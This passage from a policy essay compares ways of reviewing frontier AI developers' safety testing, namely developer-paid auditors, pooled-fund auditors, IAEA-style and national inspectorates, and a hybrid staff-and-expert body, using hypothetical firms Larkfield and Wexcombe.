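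Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on audit quality. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules could bring her business and keep out competitors. Her point about the missing definitions still holds, but her commercial interest matters more to the question of who should write them, because accreditation designed by established assurance firms might exclude a small research group that is better at testing models.

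### When the developer picks and pays

An auditor that depends on Larkfield for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from Larkfield and would expect to keep the contract for five years if it gave no bad report, for a total of $2.5 million. In the old accounting peer reviews, firms that received a bad opinion were 37 percentage points more likely than others to change reviewer. If the same held for Larkfield, a bad report would reduce the auditor's expected profit by 0.37 × $2.5 million, or $925,000.

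Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because one that approved a dangerous model might damage its reputation and lose its other clients. This incentive is weaker when there are few clients and they all prefer a lenient auditor. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that a handful of leading developers, each starting only a few projects a year, can hardly support a competitive market of private regulators. It adds that private regulators have little incentive to share what they learn and may close at any time.

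*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private reviewers can work across borders more easily than governments, and so may be the best route to international cooperation. A single auditor could apply the same terms to Larkfield in Country A and Wexcombe in Country B without waiting for a treaty, though it would still need both companies' consent.

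Brundage and colleagues accept that it is a problem for developers to pay their own auditors. They call for urgent work on alternatives, as well as disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire an auditor for a fixed term that can't be renewed. Larkfield could then neither choose the auditor nor dismiss it. The auditor should also be barred from selling Larkfield other services, because the hope of a consulting contract would give it a new reason to please the company.

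An auditor paid from a common fund is independent of Larkfield but still relies on the industry for money. If all the developers disliked the findings, they could stop paying, as American accounting firms once did. A law requiring the payments would prevent this, but it would also make the scheme much more like public inspection.

### A public inspectorate

The usual model for an international inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. The agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, compared its work to lift inspection, where a sign saying that the owner had checked the lift would be less convincing than one from an independent inspector.

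Copying this for AI would be difficult because an inspector can weigh and sample uranium, but can't measure a model's ability to help with a weapon so directly. Advanced chips would be the easiest thing to count, and Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could keep track of who owns them. Inspectors could tell from such a register that Larkfield was able to train a large model, but not whether it had tested one.

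The politics would also be harder for an AI inspectorate. Inspectors under the nuclear treaty verify the declarations of states that don't have the weapons, but AI inspectors would have to start with the most advanced developers. The governments that lead in AI also have less in common than the nuclear states, which all wanted to stop others from getting the weapons, and each might suspect the other of using inspections to learn about its companies. Trager and colleagues also consider referral to the Security Council too slow and political for AI.

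An AI reviewer could protect Larkfield's training methods the way the IAEA protected intelligence from governments. After the discovery of hidden nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA began using information from national intelligence services. To reassure them, it let only a few staff see the material, made those staff sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. It also kept its own ability to check what governments told it.

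A national inspectorate would avoid much of the diplomacy, and a legislature could let it demand records without the developer's consent. The European Commission already has some of these powers. Inspectors would be expensive because people who can judge a difficult test could earn far more at a developer. They would be independent of Larkfield but not necessarily of the government, and an administration in a dispute with a developer, as the US administration was with Anthropic in 2026, could use inspections to put pressure on it.

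The table compares the candidates. Its cost entries are rough judgements, because no full scheme of any of these kinds exists yet for AI.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Poor, because of trade secrets | Low | High | Little money, but a risk to secrets | Mostly lost customers |
| Other governments | Laws and regulators' procedures, not developers' records | Mixed: each may favour its own industry | Good on law, uneven on models | Moderate, once each state has a regulator | Trade bans, if states dare to use them |
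| The OECD, through voluntary reports | What the developer chooses to write | High, but it makes no findings about companies | Good at running reviews, little tested on models | Low | Reputation only |
| Auditors whom the developer picks and pays | As deep as the contract allows | Doubtful | High at a few organisations | Moderate | Up to boards, customers and insurers |
| Public inspectorate | Deep, if the law allows it | High towards developers, lower towards the government | Hard to recruit | High | Fines and restrictions |

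### A permanent staff, borrowed experts and a public authority

A hybrid could combine some of these strengths. A permanent staff would lead each review and write the findings, experts on loan from competitors would advise it, and a public authority would receive the results. The tax peer review system already has a permanent staff that does most of the work, and the nuclear operators' institute borrows experts from other companies.

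Suppose the staff has 50 people and costs 20 million dollars a year, including computing. If developers paid in proportion to their revenue and Larkfield's share were a quarter, it would pay 5 million dollars, or 0.05 per cent of its annual revenue of 10 billion. The developers would commit the money for five years at a time, so that none could cut the budget after a bad report. A board with a majority from outside the industry would appoint the director.

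To review Larkfield's biology test, the staff would read the records and interview the testers on Larkfield's premises. They would then ask a biologist on loan from Wexcombe whether the test would have revealed a dangerous ability. She would see the test's design and results, but not Larkfield's release dates or training methods. She would answer in writing and have no vote. If she called the test inadequate, the staff would ask an expert with no tie to Wexcombe the same question before reaching a conclusion. Larkfield could correct errors and publish a reply.

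The staff would send the full finding to the authority and publish a grade with a short explanation. They would report a serious danger immediately. Larkfield might have 60 days to fix a lesser fault before they reported it. In Europe the authority could be the Commission's AI Office, and in California the attorney general.

Putting a permanent staff in charge addresses the main weakness of using competitors or auditors chosen by the developer, because the people writing the finding would not gain from Larkfield's delay or fear losing a contract with it. The staff would still depend on the industry for money and might, over the years, come to share the developers' views. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could re-examine a sample of the staff's reviews.

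The borrowed experts would supply skills that a public body or the OECD might struggle to hire. Removing their vote limits the harm from a biased opinion, but they would still remember what they read. An expert who hopes to work for Larkfield one day may also be too lenient. The staff would therefore need enough knowledge of their own to notice a poor answer.

Findings sent to an authority could have consequences, unlike voluntary reports or the White House Accord. But the authority could still decline to act, and Washington has no federal inspectorate to receive the findings. An authority might also be too quick to act against a company the government disliked. Publishing the grade and Larkfield's reply would make inaction and abuse easier to see.

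Other governments could then review the authority, checking whether it had the legal powers it needed and whether it read the findings and responded on time. They could do this from laws, statistics and correspondence, much as tax reviewers do. The six companies in the accord could start sooner by writing the same access, publication and reporting terms into their auditors' contracts, provided their lawyers were satisfied that doing so together was legal. Developers outside the accord, including all the Chinese ones, would remain unreviewed until their own governments or customers gave them a reason to join.
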